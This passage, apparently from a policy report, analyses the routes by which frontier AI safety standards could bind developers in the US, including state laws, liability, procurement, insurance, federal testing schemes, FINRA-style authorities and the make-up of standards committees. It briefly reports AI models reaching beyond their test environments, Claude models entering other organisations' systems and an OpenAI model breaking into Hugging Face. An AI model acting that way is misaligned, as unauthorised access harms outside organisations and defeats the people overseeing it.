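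The same section encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures at least as good as industry best practice. If the industry settles on publishing very little, a developer can easily meet that benchmark.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, it requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but it is stricter in some respects. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee developers. It may be better placed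 than a busy attorney general to notice when a company doesn't follow a standard mentioned in its framework.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) calls the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028.

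A developer audited against its own framework will find it easy to pass if the framework is vague. An outside standard gives the developer less control over the criteria and lets the auditor defend her findings by citing a text that neither of them wrote. Auditors may therefore use a recognised standard even where the law doesn't require one. INCITS has about 13 months to finish its framework before the audit duty begins, which seems short for a project with no public draft. ISO/IEC 42001 is already available, but an auditor who relied on it would learn mostly about the company's procedures.

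The choice of auditor matters as much as the text of the rules. If AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, Illinois could repeat the problem seen in Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their auditors, who reported many false pollution readings.

All three laws are also vulnerable to Congress, which could override them with a federal one.

### Laws that reward companies for following a standard

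Some states offer companies protection in court if they follow a standard, instead of requiring them to follow it. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that suffers a data breach has a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

Texas uses a similar idea in its AI law, in force since January 2026. The law forbids a short list of practices, such as building an AI system to encourage people to harm themselves. A company can escape liability if it finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI profile of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

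Both states treat new editions differently from federal agencies. Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. Ohio gives companies a year to comply after a revision. That keeps the defence up to date, though it also lets NIST change who qualifies for protection in Texas by publishing a new document.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and met other conditions. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and began replacing it with a narrower one before it had taken effect. A company that bought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly for that defence may have wasted its money.

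These defences have little to do with catastrophic risk so far. Texas's list concerns deliberate misuse, and Colorado's law was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A legislature could extend them to frontier models, but it would need to require a demanding standard. If following ISO/IEC 42001 were a complete defence, the developer in the earlier example might owe the victims nothing, even though its filter let through 3% of requests for help with a virus.

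### What a judge makes of a standard

Even without such a law, a standard can decide a lawsuit. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Judges and juries often look at what the industry does, and a published standard is convenient evidence of that.

In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Hardly any tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held the owner responsible anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must have the final say on what care requires.

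Frontier developers are in much the same position as the tug owners. If they all ran cheap benchmark comparisons and none ran trials with novices, each could tell a court that it had followed industry practice, but the court could still decide that the whole industry had been careless. A standard that recommended trials would help the plaintiff, even against a developer that had never agreed to follow it, because the developer could no longer say that nobody had thought of them.

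Standards writers can be liable too. In the early 1980s, before a direct test for HIV existed, the American Association of Blood Banks declined to recommend another test that could have helped screen out infected blood. William Snyder caught the virus from a transfusion in 1984. In 1996 New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association had owed him a duty of care, partly because blood banks relied on its standards. Courts elsewhere have often been less willing to hold trade associations liable, but the Forum's lawyers have presumably noticed the case. It could lead the Forum to take more care over its advice, or to describe that advice as optional.

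Negligence law works slowly, and usually only after someone is hurt. A plaintiff would also have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model, which is difficult if the attacker also used textbooks. If an epidemic killed a million people and courts awarded $1 million for each death, damages would total $1 trillion, far more than most developers could pay. SB 53 doesn't help victims much, since according to Latham & Watkins it imposes no downstream liability on developers. American courts have not yet settled how much weight to give an AI safety standard.

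### Broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices before anyone is harmed. If a developer falsely advertises that its model meets ISO/IEC 42001, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deception. It has used this power in cases about AI products. In 2024, for example, it accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its AI scanners found weapons in schools.

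The FTC's first deception case against a company usually ends in an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys. The larger gap is that deception law only covers companies that have made a promise. If a developer never claimed to meet a standard, the FTC would have to rely on its separate power over unfair practices, which is harder to use.

Companies also make such promises to shareholders. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) explains that the company included this warning because securities law required it. Investors can also sue a listed company that misleads them. If Anthropic told them that it followed a testing standard and its share price collapsed when they learned otherwise, it could face a large claim. But such a lawsuit would compensate only the investors,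 not anyone the model had hurt.

### Customers and insurers

A customer can make a standard binding by putting it in a contract. The seller then has to follow it or risk losing the sale and perhaps paying damages. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim to the federal government about meeting such a requirement can owe three times the government's losses.

The Pentagon already does this for cybersecurity. Since November 2025 it has been phasing in contract clauses that require suppliers to show they protect sensitive information as NIST recommends. Its clauses continued to use the second revision of NIST's guidance after NIST published the third, so contracts can fall behind a standard just as regulations do.

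The same could happen with frontier AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs national security agencies to make sure the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An official needs a definition of "controllable" before writing it into a contract, and ISO/IEC TS 8200, SC 42's specification on controllability, is one possible source.

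A contract covers what the customer buys, so a hospital could insist on a certified chatbot while its supplier trained a much more dangerous model outside the contract. Large customers may also have less power than they seem to, because only a few companies sell the best models. If all of those companies refuse a clause, a customer has to drop it or settle for a weaker model.

Insurers can also enforce standards by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, wrote its own standard for AI agents and connects it to audits and insurance. Other insurers have moved away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

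Insurance is better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to catastrophes. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $100 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $200 million or $200 billion. It has good reason to ask about faulty customer-service agents, but no financial reason to care how far the damage from an epidemic would exceed its limit.

### A listing rule for AI safety

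On 1 December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange announced that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes proposals for an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and for public reporting on them.

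Exchanges are self-regulatory organisations that write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. They submit proposed listing rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The exchange followed this procedure in June 2019, when it filed a rule that would require listed companies to have long-term policies (Federal Register, 2019). The SEC normally has 45 days after publication to decide, and can extend its review to 240. If it approves the AI proposals, they would bind companies through their listing agreements, and the exchange could delist a company that refused the examination.

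The weak point is the exchange's small size, because a company that dislikes the examination can list elsewhere. Eric Ries, who wrote a popular book for start-up founders, created the LTSE to reward companies that plan for the long term. It opened in 2020 and attracted its first two companies, Twilio and Asana, the following year. Fortune (2021) described American listings as a contest between the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. Anthropic chose Nasdaq, so an LTSE rule wouldn't apply to it unless it listed on both.

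The proposal could still matter if a larger exchange copied it. The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) has had influence beyond its own listings before. Its petition to relax quarterly reporting led to an SEC proposal, according to the LTSE's *LTSE Petition on Quarterly Reporting Reform Advances to SEC Proposal Stage*.

Opponents would also have a legal argument. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC-approved Nasdaq rule on board diversity because the rule had too little to do with the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act. The LTSE can answer that investors need to know about risks that might destroy a company. That's a decent argument for making companies report on their safeguards, but it would be a weaker one for a rule on when a developer must hold back a model.

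### The federal government's voluntary tests

The federal government has been testing frontier models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with what is now NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk reported that the center could examine models before and after release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This makes it easier to find out what a model can do.

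CAISI's findings can lead companies to improve their models, but the center has no power to stop a release. The Congressional Research Service adds that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. Over time, the center could still use what it learns to improve standards, since it has had inside access to several companies' models and few standards committees have.

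#### The June executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second scheme. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

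Taking part is voluntary. According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), an earlier draft had a much longer review period. By July, officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks and timelines for releasing advanced models, and over who should get access to them in the United States and abroad.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the system "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*.

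These arrangements work very differently from an American National Standard, though officials and journalists have called them standards. INCITS answers in writing when a biologist objects to a threshold in one of its drafts, but the NSA's threshold is secret, so a security researcher who suspects that it is too high can't check. Some secrecy makes sense, because a list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would be useful to hackers, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch.

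The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models have reached it, and that nobody outside checks its work. It proposes federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, as independent assessors. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order has none. Outside assessors would need time, but these centres already have secure buildings and staff with the right clearances.

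The order has gaps even if the NSA makes no mistakes. It concerns cyberattacks, so it might not cover a model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. A developer can also refuse to take part, though the government can pressure it in other ways. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

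#### What companies and critics want from Congress

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluations that a model must undergo before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Six days later, a coalition of advocacy groups also called for binding rules and independent audits in a letter to senators, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, published. The coalition wanted "the government, not AI companies" to set the standards and states to remain free to go further.

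The two sides agree on more than one might expect, and their remaining disagreement is partly about who writes the details. If Congress only told an agency to require "appropriate testing", the 1995 Act would push the agency towards a private consensus standard. The obvious candidate would be the INCITS framework, which draws on the companies' own published processes. A law that took the power to set rules away from AI companies could therefore return part of it through federal standards policy. To prevent this, Congress would have to tell the agency to write its own tests and give it enough money to hire people who can.

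| Route | Who enforces it | Binding force for frontier AI in December 2026 | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule that names a standard | The agency that wrote the rule | None yet | New editions don't bind until the agency adopts them |
| California's SB 53 | State Attorney General | Developers must publish a framework and comply with it | A vague promise is hard to break |
| New York's RAISE Act | State officials | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Developers still write their own frameworks |
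| Illinois's SB 315 | State officials | Starts on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Audits depend on good criteria and independent auditors |
| Legal protection for following a framework | Courts, when a company raises the defence | Texas has one, but for other kinds of harm | An easy standard could protect a careless company |
| Negligence lawsuits | Courts | A standard can be evidence of reasonable care | They usually come after the harm |
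| Action against deceptive claims | The FTC and, for listed companies, the SEC and investors | Applies to what companies say about safety | A company can avoid making claims |
| Procurement | The customer | Whatever the contract requires | Covers only what the customer buys |
| Insurance | The insurer | Conditions in individual policies | Insurers don't pay for losses above the policy limit |
| LTSE listing rule | The exchange, under the SEC's supervision | None unless the SEC approves it | Companies can list elsewhere |
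| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; taking part is voluntary | No legal duty, but some pressure to join | The threshold is secret and covers only cyberattacks |
| CAISI testing agreements | Nobody can use them to block a release | Companies agree to give access | The center can't require changes to a model |

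## The plan for a self-regulatory authority modelled on Wall Street's

In 2026, several plans to oversee frontier AI took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that American brokerages fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to belong to it, so a brokerage that dislikes its rules has almost nowhere else to go, whereas a company that dislikes one stock exchange's rules can list on another. The plans differed mainly in how much of the government's role they kept.

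### How FINRA works

Suppose a brokerage routinely overcharges its customers for bonds. FINRA has a rule on fair prices, and its examiners visit firms to check their records. If the brokerage refuses to hand over documents, FINRA can suspend it after 21 days' notice, and expel it if it still hasn't complied within three months. If the examiners find the overcharging, FINRA can fine the brokerage, order it to repay its customers or, in a serious enough case, expel it. An expelled brokerage generally can't deal with the public anywhere in the United States.

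The SEC has to approve most new FINRA rules before they take effect, can change existing ones, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body would otherwise be using government power without supervision. If Congress gave an AI authority the power to keep models off the market, it would presumably have to have a federal agency supervise that authority too.

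FINRA also requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, as Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy explain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. That requirement comes from FINRA's own by-laws, since the Securities Exchange Act requires only fair representation of members and some directors from outside the business. An AI body could therefore copy FINRA's board without a new law, but it would need one to copy most of FINRA's powers.

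| What FINRA has | Where it comes from | What a purely private AI body would have |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | The Securities Exchange Act | Companies that chose to join, and could leave |
| Steady income from fees | Firms must pay to stay in business | Dues that a large member could threaten to withhold |
| Binding rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC approves most of them | Rules that members accept by contract, with no agency checking them |
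| Examinations | FINRA's rules, backed by the threat of exclusion from the industry | Whatever access members agree to give |
| Fines and expulsion | The Act requires FINRA to discipline members, and the SEC hears appeals | Fines by contract; an expelled company could go on selling its models |
| A board with a public majority | FINRA's by-laws | The same, if its founders wanted it |

Companies can agree to some penalties by contract, without a statute. Sports leagues fine their clubs this way, and AI companies could promise to pay $100 million whenever they released a model that had failed a test. But the companies would negotiate those terms themselves, and the company most likely to fail a test would have the least reason to sign.

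Congress allowed brokers to form a supervised association in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor soon followed, but membership did not become compulsory for all brokers until 1983. In the meantime, the association could require its members to charge non-members the same prices as the general public, so a firm that wanted dealers' prices had to join. An AI authority could try something similar, for example by having cloud companies charge non-members more for computing power. But Congress had expressly permitted the brokers' rule, and without such permission the AI authority's rule would invite an antitrust case.

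### What Hassabis proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a different model about a month before Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis published his plan. According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei wanted the government to consider regulating AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a government agency, supervises aviation. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers.

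On 14 July 2026, Hassabis called for a US-led standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would have federal oversight and could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Industry would probably provide most of the money, since the body would need well-paid specialists and a lot of computing power.

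The body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, whichever country it came from and whether or not the public could download it. European and Californian law instead use the amount of computing power that went into training. Benchmarks can catch a capable model that took little computing power to train, but a developer might be tempted to make its model do badly on them.

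Developers would share their frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. Its tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. At first it would consult the companies when writing these tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Hassabis expects the tests to change perhaps every quarter.

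Taking part would be voluntary until the testing had proved "effective and robust". After that, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis thinks this requirement could follow quickly, but it would need a law because no federal agency has general power over frontier models. Someone would also have to decide when the tests were good enough, and the companies that fund the body would have an interest in that decision.

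Thirty days is enough time to run benchmarks and attack a model's safeguards, but probably not to run a laboratory trial with several hundred novices, which is closer to the most realistic kind of test that the Frontier Model Forum describes. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face while the model was still in testing, so a review before release would have come too late. FINRA has also had trouble with the limits of its jurisdiction. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business that was largely outside their jurisdiction.

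### How the government dropped out

Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists two of Hassabis's rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, among the idea's supporters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in July the heads of three leading developers, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, all wanted outside testing before release and a body with the power to certify compliance and limit access to systems it considered too dangerous.

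On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for an authority modelled on FINRA, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. The proposal later stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information.

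The companies went ahead without the government. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies planned to run the body without government oversight and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

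According to Stan, the Authority would set standards for testing models before release, set standards for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Certifying auditors would fill a gap, because people who test frontier models have no accreditation scheme of their own. But the companies have not explained what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules. By early December 2026, they had not announced its launch, its chief executive or its final rules.

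The three companies also had not explained how the Authority would fit with the Frontier Model Forum, to which they all belong. The two bodies would overlap on testing, on which the Forum has already published detailed guidance. The Forum could go on comparing companies' methods while the Authority made some of those methods binding on its members. The Forum's reports could then become rules without the public comments and appeals that ANSI requires. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the other members of the Forum, might also object if three competitors decided how to test everyone's models.

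### The White House accord

The White House meanwhile made a looser arrangement with a different group of companies. Forum members Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the accord of 29 September, as did Nvidia and xAI, which are not members. Amazon and Microsoft, which are also members, did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four parts as layers of controls. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of them and make sure someone fixes the problems.

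The monitoring is also supposed to stop models from hacking into other systems. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission.

None of these commitments had a date until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House statement lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

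| Commitment in September | Date set in December | What a company could still leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on what models can do and how they behave | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Getting the controls to work, which has no date |
| An internal team to check the controls | Form it by 31 December | Giving the team power to delay a release |
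| An outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December | Finishing an audit, which has no date |
| An independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January | The meeting itself, which is only an aim |

The order of the dates is odd, because an auditor who started on 31 December might have to wait a month before the company had any minimum standards to audit. Those standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could write different ones. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover.

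The companies also choose their auditors. Avani Desai sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*), though her own firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a stricter rule. The board committees may be less independent than they sound. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls most of the company's votes, so the directors who check on management depend on him for their seats.

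#### If a company misses a deadline

The accord has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that in October the task force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord did not give the task force the power to fine anyone.

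A company that hired its auditor late, in February, would break its promise to the White House but probably no law. But if it hid the delay from customers, it could face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, and plaintiffs could cite the delay as evidence of carelessness. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

According to Faisal, the task force will communicate with the six companies through the Frontier Model Forum rather than individually. Reuters' account doesn't mention this. If Faisal is right, a private association has gained a semi-official role, and Nvidia and SpaceX would have to deal with the government through a group their competitors run, unless they joined it.

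### What FINRA's design doesn't settle

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy published their analysis in July, when federal supervision still looked likely. They thought a FINRA-style body could work, but that public trust in it would depend on five problems. Nguyen and Tabassi have both worked on AI in government, Nguyen as the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi as NIST's chief AI adviser.

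Their first concern about independence is funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. The public majority on FINRA's board offers some protection, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which public members' interests gradually change. A professor with no ties to the industry might join the board, five years later advise an investment fund that owns shares in AI companies, and still count as a public member if nobody had updated the definition.

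An AI authority modelled on FINRA would face a national security problem that FINRA never had. A foreign army would have no use for evidence that a brokerage overcharged its customers, but it would want to know that a model can shut down a power grid. A body with early access to every developer's models would therefore be a prime target for spies. If the intelligence agencies took it over to protect those secrets, it could become an extension of them without the controls that usually apply to them. If they stayed away, it might never examine the most dangerous capabilities. Testing each model on its developer's own computers would reduce the risk of theft, but the developer would then control what the testers saw.

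Access is already a weakness of outside testing, because companies grant it one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it. FINRA's examiners can demand access, because a brokerage that shuts them out loses its business. An AI body without that power could examine only what companies chose to show it, even if its board were completely independent. It would also have to hire from a small pool of experts, most of whom work for the companies.

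Examiners would also have less to measure against. FINRA can compare the price a customer paid for a bond with what others paid on the same day. Testers of AI models have no comparable figure, and a model can change soon after they certify it.

The authors also doubt that the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, though Hassabis hopes it would be the starting point for them. Americans might distrust a body that tested for bioweapons but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Adding those subjects could win more trust, but it would give a small staff much more to do, and disputes over jobs could delay urgent work on biology.

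#### Keeping company money away from the definitions

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate three functions that FINRA-style plans tend to combine: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building testing tools, and running evaluations. Funding for the definitions would come only from outside the industry. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use, perhaps through MLCommons, the benchmark consortium.

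This split is sensible, partly because writing definitions costs much less than testing. A testing body that employed 200 specialists at $400,000 each would spend $80 million a year before buying any computing power, about 27 times what the Frontier Model Forum took in during 2025. If three companies shared the bill equally, each could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget. Employing 20 people to write definitions at the same pay would cost $8 million a year, which a government or a few foundations could afford.

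Neutral funding may be hard to find, however, because some of the philanthropists who care most about AI safety made their fortunes in technology or have invested in AI. Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors to the Forum's AI Safety Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. The rule also covers only funding. A writer paid by a foundation who has never tested a frontier model will probably ask the companies' engineers how to do it, and may still adopt their definitions.

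### The case for starting without the government

Supporters of a private authority can point to how little Congress has done. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on AI legislation "elusive" and said an earlier set of congressional proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. President Trump opposes new AI safety legislation. Under these conditions, the realistic alternative to a private body in 2027 may be six companies each following its own internal standards.

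A private body could also pay more than the civil service, change its tests every few months, and gain experience that a later law could build on. The brokers' association worked for more than 40 years before membership became compulsory for everyone. A developer that already runs expensive tests may welcome rules that make its competitors run them too.

That last argument works best if the careless developers join. A company that wants to release quickly gains most by staying outside while its competitors slow down, and a private authority can't force it to join. An authority with three members would also leave out Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. The brokers had the SEC's backing from the start, even while membership was optional, and Congress later gave the SEC direct authority over the firms that stayed out.

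Critics also doubt that companies will restrain themselves when doing so is against their interests. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Stan reports that Bill Gates also thinks self-regulation isn't enough.

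Even Microsoft, one of the companies, wants more. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that government testing of the most advanced models should be mandatory before release, and that countries should discuss whether to forbid the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft wants governments to build on the standards and practices that industry is already developing, but to keep authority over the requirements. Companies would still have a large influence on the details under that plan, but a public official could overrule them.

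### The case for hazard levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have federal agencies, rather than the companies, define levels of hazard for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would do this together and publish the levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

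The scheme copies the way the Department of Energy categorises nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory that works with Ebola can't decide for itself which safeguards are enough. Under the November proposal, a developer whose model could help someone make a virus would likewise have to use the safeguards set for that level of risk, whatever its management thought of the risk.

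An elected government has a better claim to decide how much danger the public should accept than an authority founded by three companies. Common levels of acceptable danger would also give examiners a standard to enforce and courts a standard to compare a developer's conduct with.

The six-month timetable is harder to believe. NIST took 16 months to publish its first full zero draft, on the much easier subject of documentation, and here many agencies would have to agree on loss of control. Biosafety levels are also based on long experience with particular germs, whereas the agencies would be classifying models that nobody had used before. The proposal's plan to test the levels against real incidents suggests that the agencies could start with rough levels and correct them after incidents. Because no company could change these levels alone, they may still be better than more precise levels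 that a company can change by itself.

The proposal would also put independent examiners inside the companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear power plants. An examiner who was there every day could see a model before anyone decided to release it, and could have asked about monitoring before the break-in at Hugging Face. But she might gradually come to see the company's problems as its managers do. To prevent this, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant. With only a handful of frontier developers, an AI examiner would soon run out of companies to move to, and might then take a job at one of them.

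## Who sits on the committees, who pays, and what competition law allows

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would found the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, so it's clear whose interests it would represent at first. It's harder to tell whose interests are represented on JTC 21, the committee that writes the EU's AI standards, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of its members and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attends meetings.

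For its 2025 study, Corporate Europe Observatory made its own list of 143 people linked to the JTC21 committee. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom others had named in posts or whose speaker profiles mentioned the committee.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
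| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others, presumably including standards bodies and public authorities | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The study's main finding is that industry makes up 55% of the committee, if consultants are classed as industry. Without them the share is 38%. Neither figure is clearly right, because consultants at firms such as Deloitte don't have to name their clients.

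The list is also incomplete, since the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts take part. If there were exactly 200, industry's share could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 missing experts were. The group sees no reason to think that self-reporting biased its sample, but consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

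Membership lists from national committees don't have that problem and show a similar pattern. Industry has more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society has 4% of the French places and two of the 89 British ones. These committees matter because national bodies cast the formal votes in JTC 21.

There is less evidence about who sits on SC 42. The most recent figures the group could find came from a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, in which companies and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. The group also reported that SC 42's chair was a vice president at Huawei's research arm. The chair is an American whom ANSI nominated, so a count of participants by country would not show the link to Huawei. INCITS has not published a breakdown of the people working on its frontier project.

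### What a head count leaves out

One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries, who all turned out to have the same line manager, made very similar points and appeared to have reached a consensus. By contrast, a charity with one office usually joins only one national committee.

Most members also do little of the work. An officer on one national AI committee said that about 20 people follow its work and at most five write the standards. A company with an internal policy can offer it as the first draft. Company employees had edited six of the seven ISO and IEC standards with named editors that JTC 21 was considering.

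American technology companies lost one of JTC 21's biggest arguments. They pushed the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard, but it wrote EN 18286 instead. European experts also objected to ISO's definition of risk, which nobody had challenged in SC 42, according to one expert who sits on both committees.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 held up the work for more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay. Their suspicion is hard to prove, and the study relies on just over ten interviews, several of them anonymous. The group that chose the interviewees also campaigns against corporate influence.

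### What one seat costs

Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation, said that taking part in meetings and collecting her members' views is a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. White and Larsson (2025), of Lund University, also attribute civil society's small role to the other work people have to give up to take part.

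The table gives a rough estimate of those costs, assuming that a charity's employee costs €70,000 a year, including overheads, and works 220 days. It includes two trips because JTC 21 held plenary meetings in Dublin in February 2024 and in Turin that November. The salary, the travel costs and the €1,000 fee are also assumptions, and national bodies set their own fees.

| Yearly cost | One day a week | Full time |
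|---|---|---|
| Staff time | €14,000 | €70,000 |
| Two trips at €1,500 each | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| National membership fee | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Four published standards at 159 Swiss francs each | €700 | €700 |
| Total | €18,700 | €74,700 |

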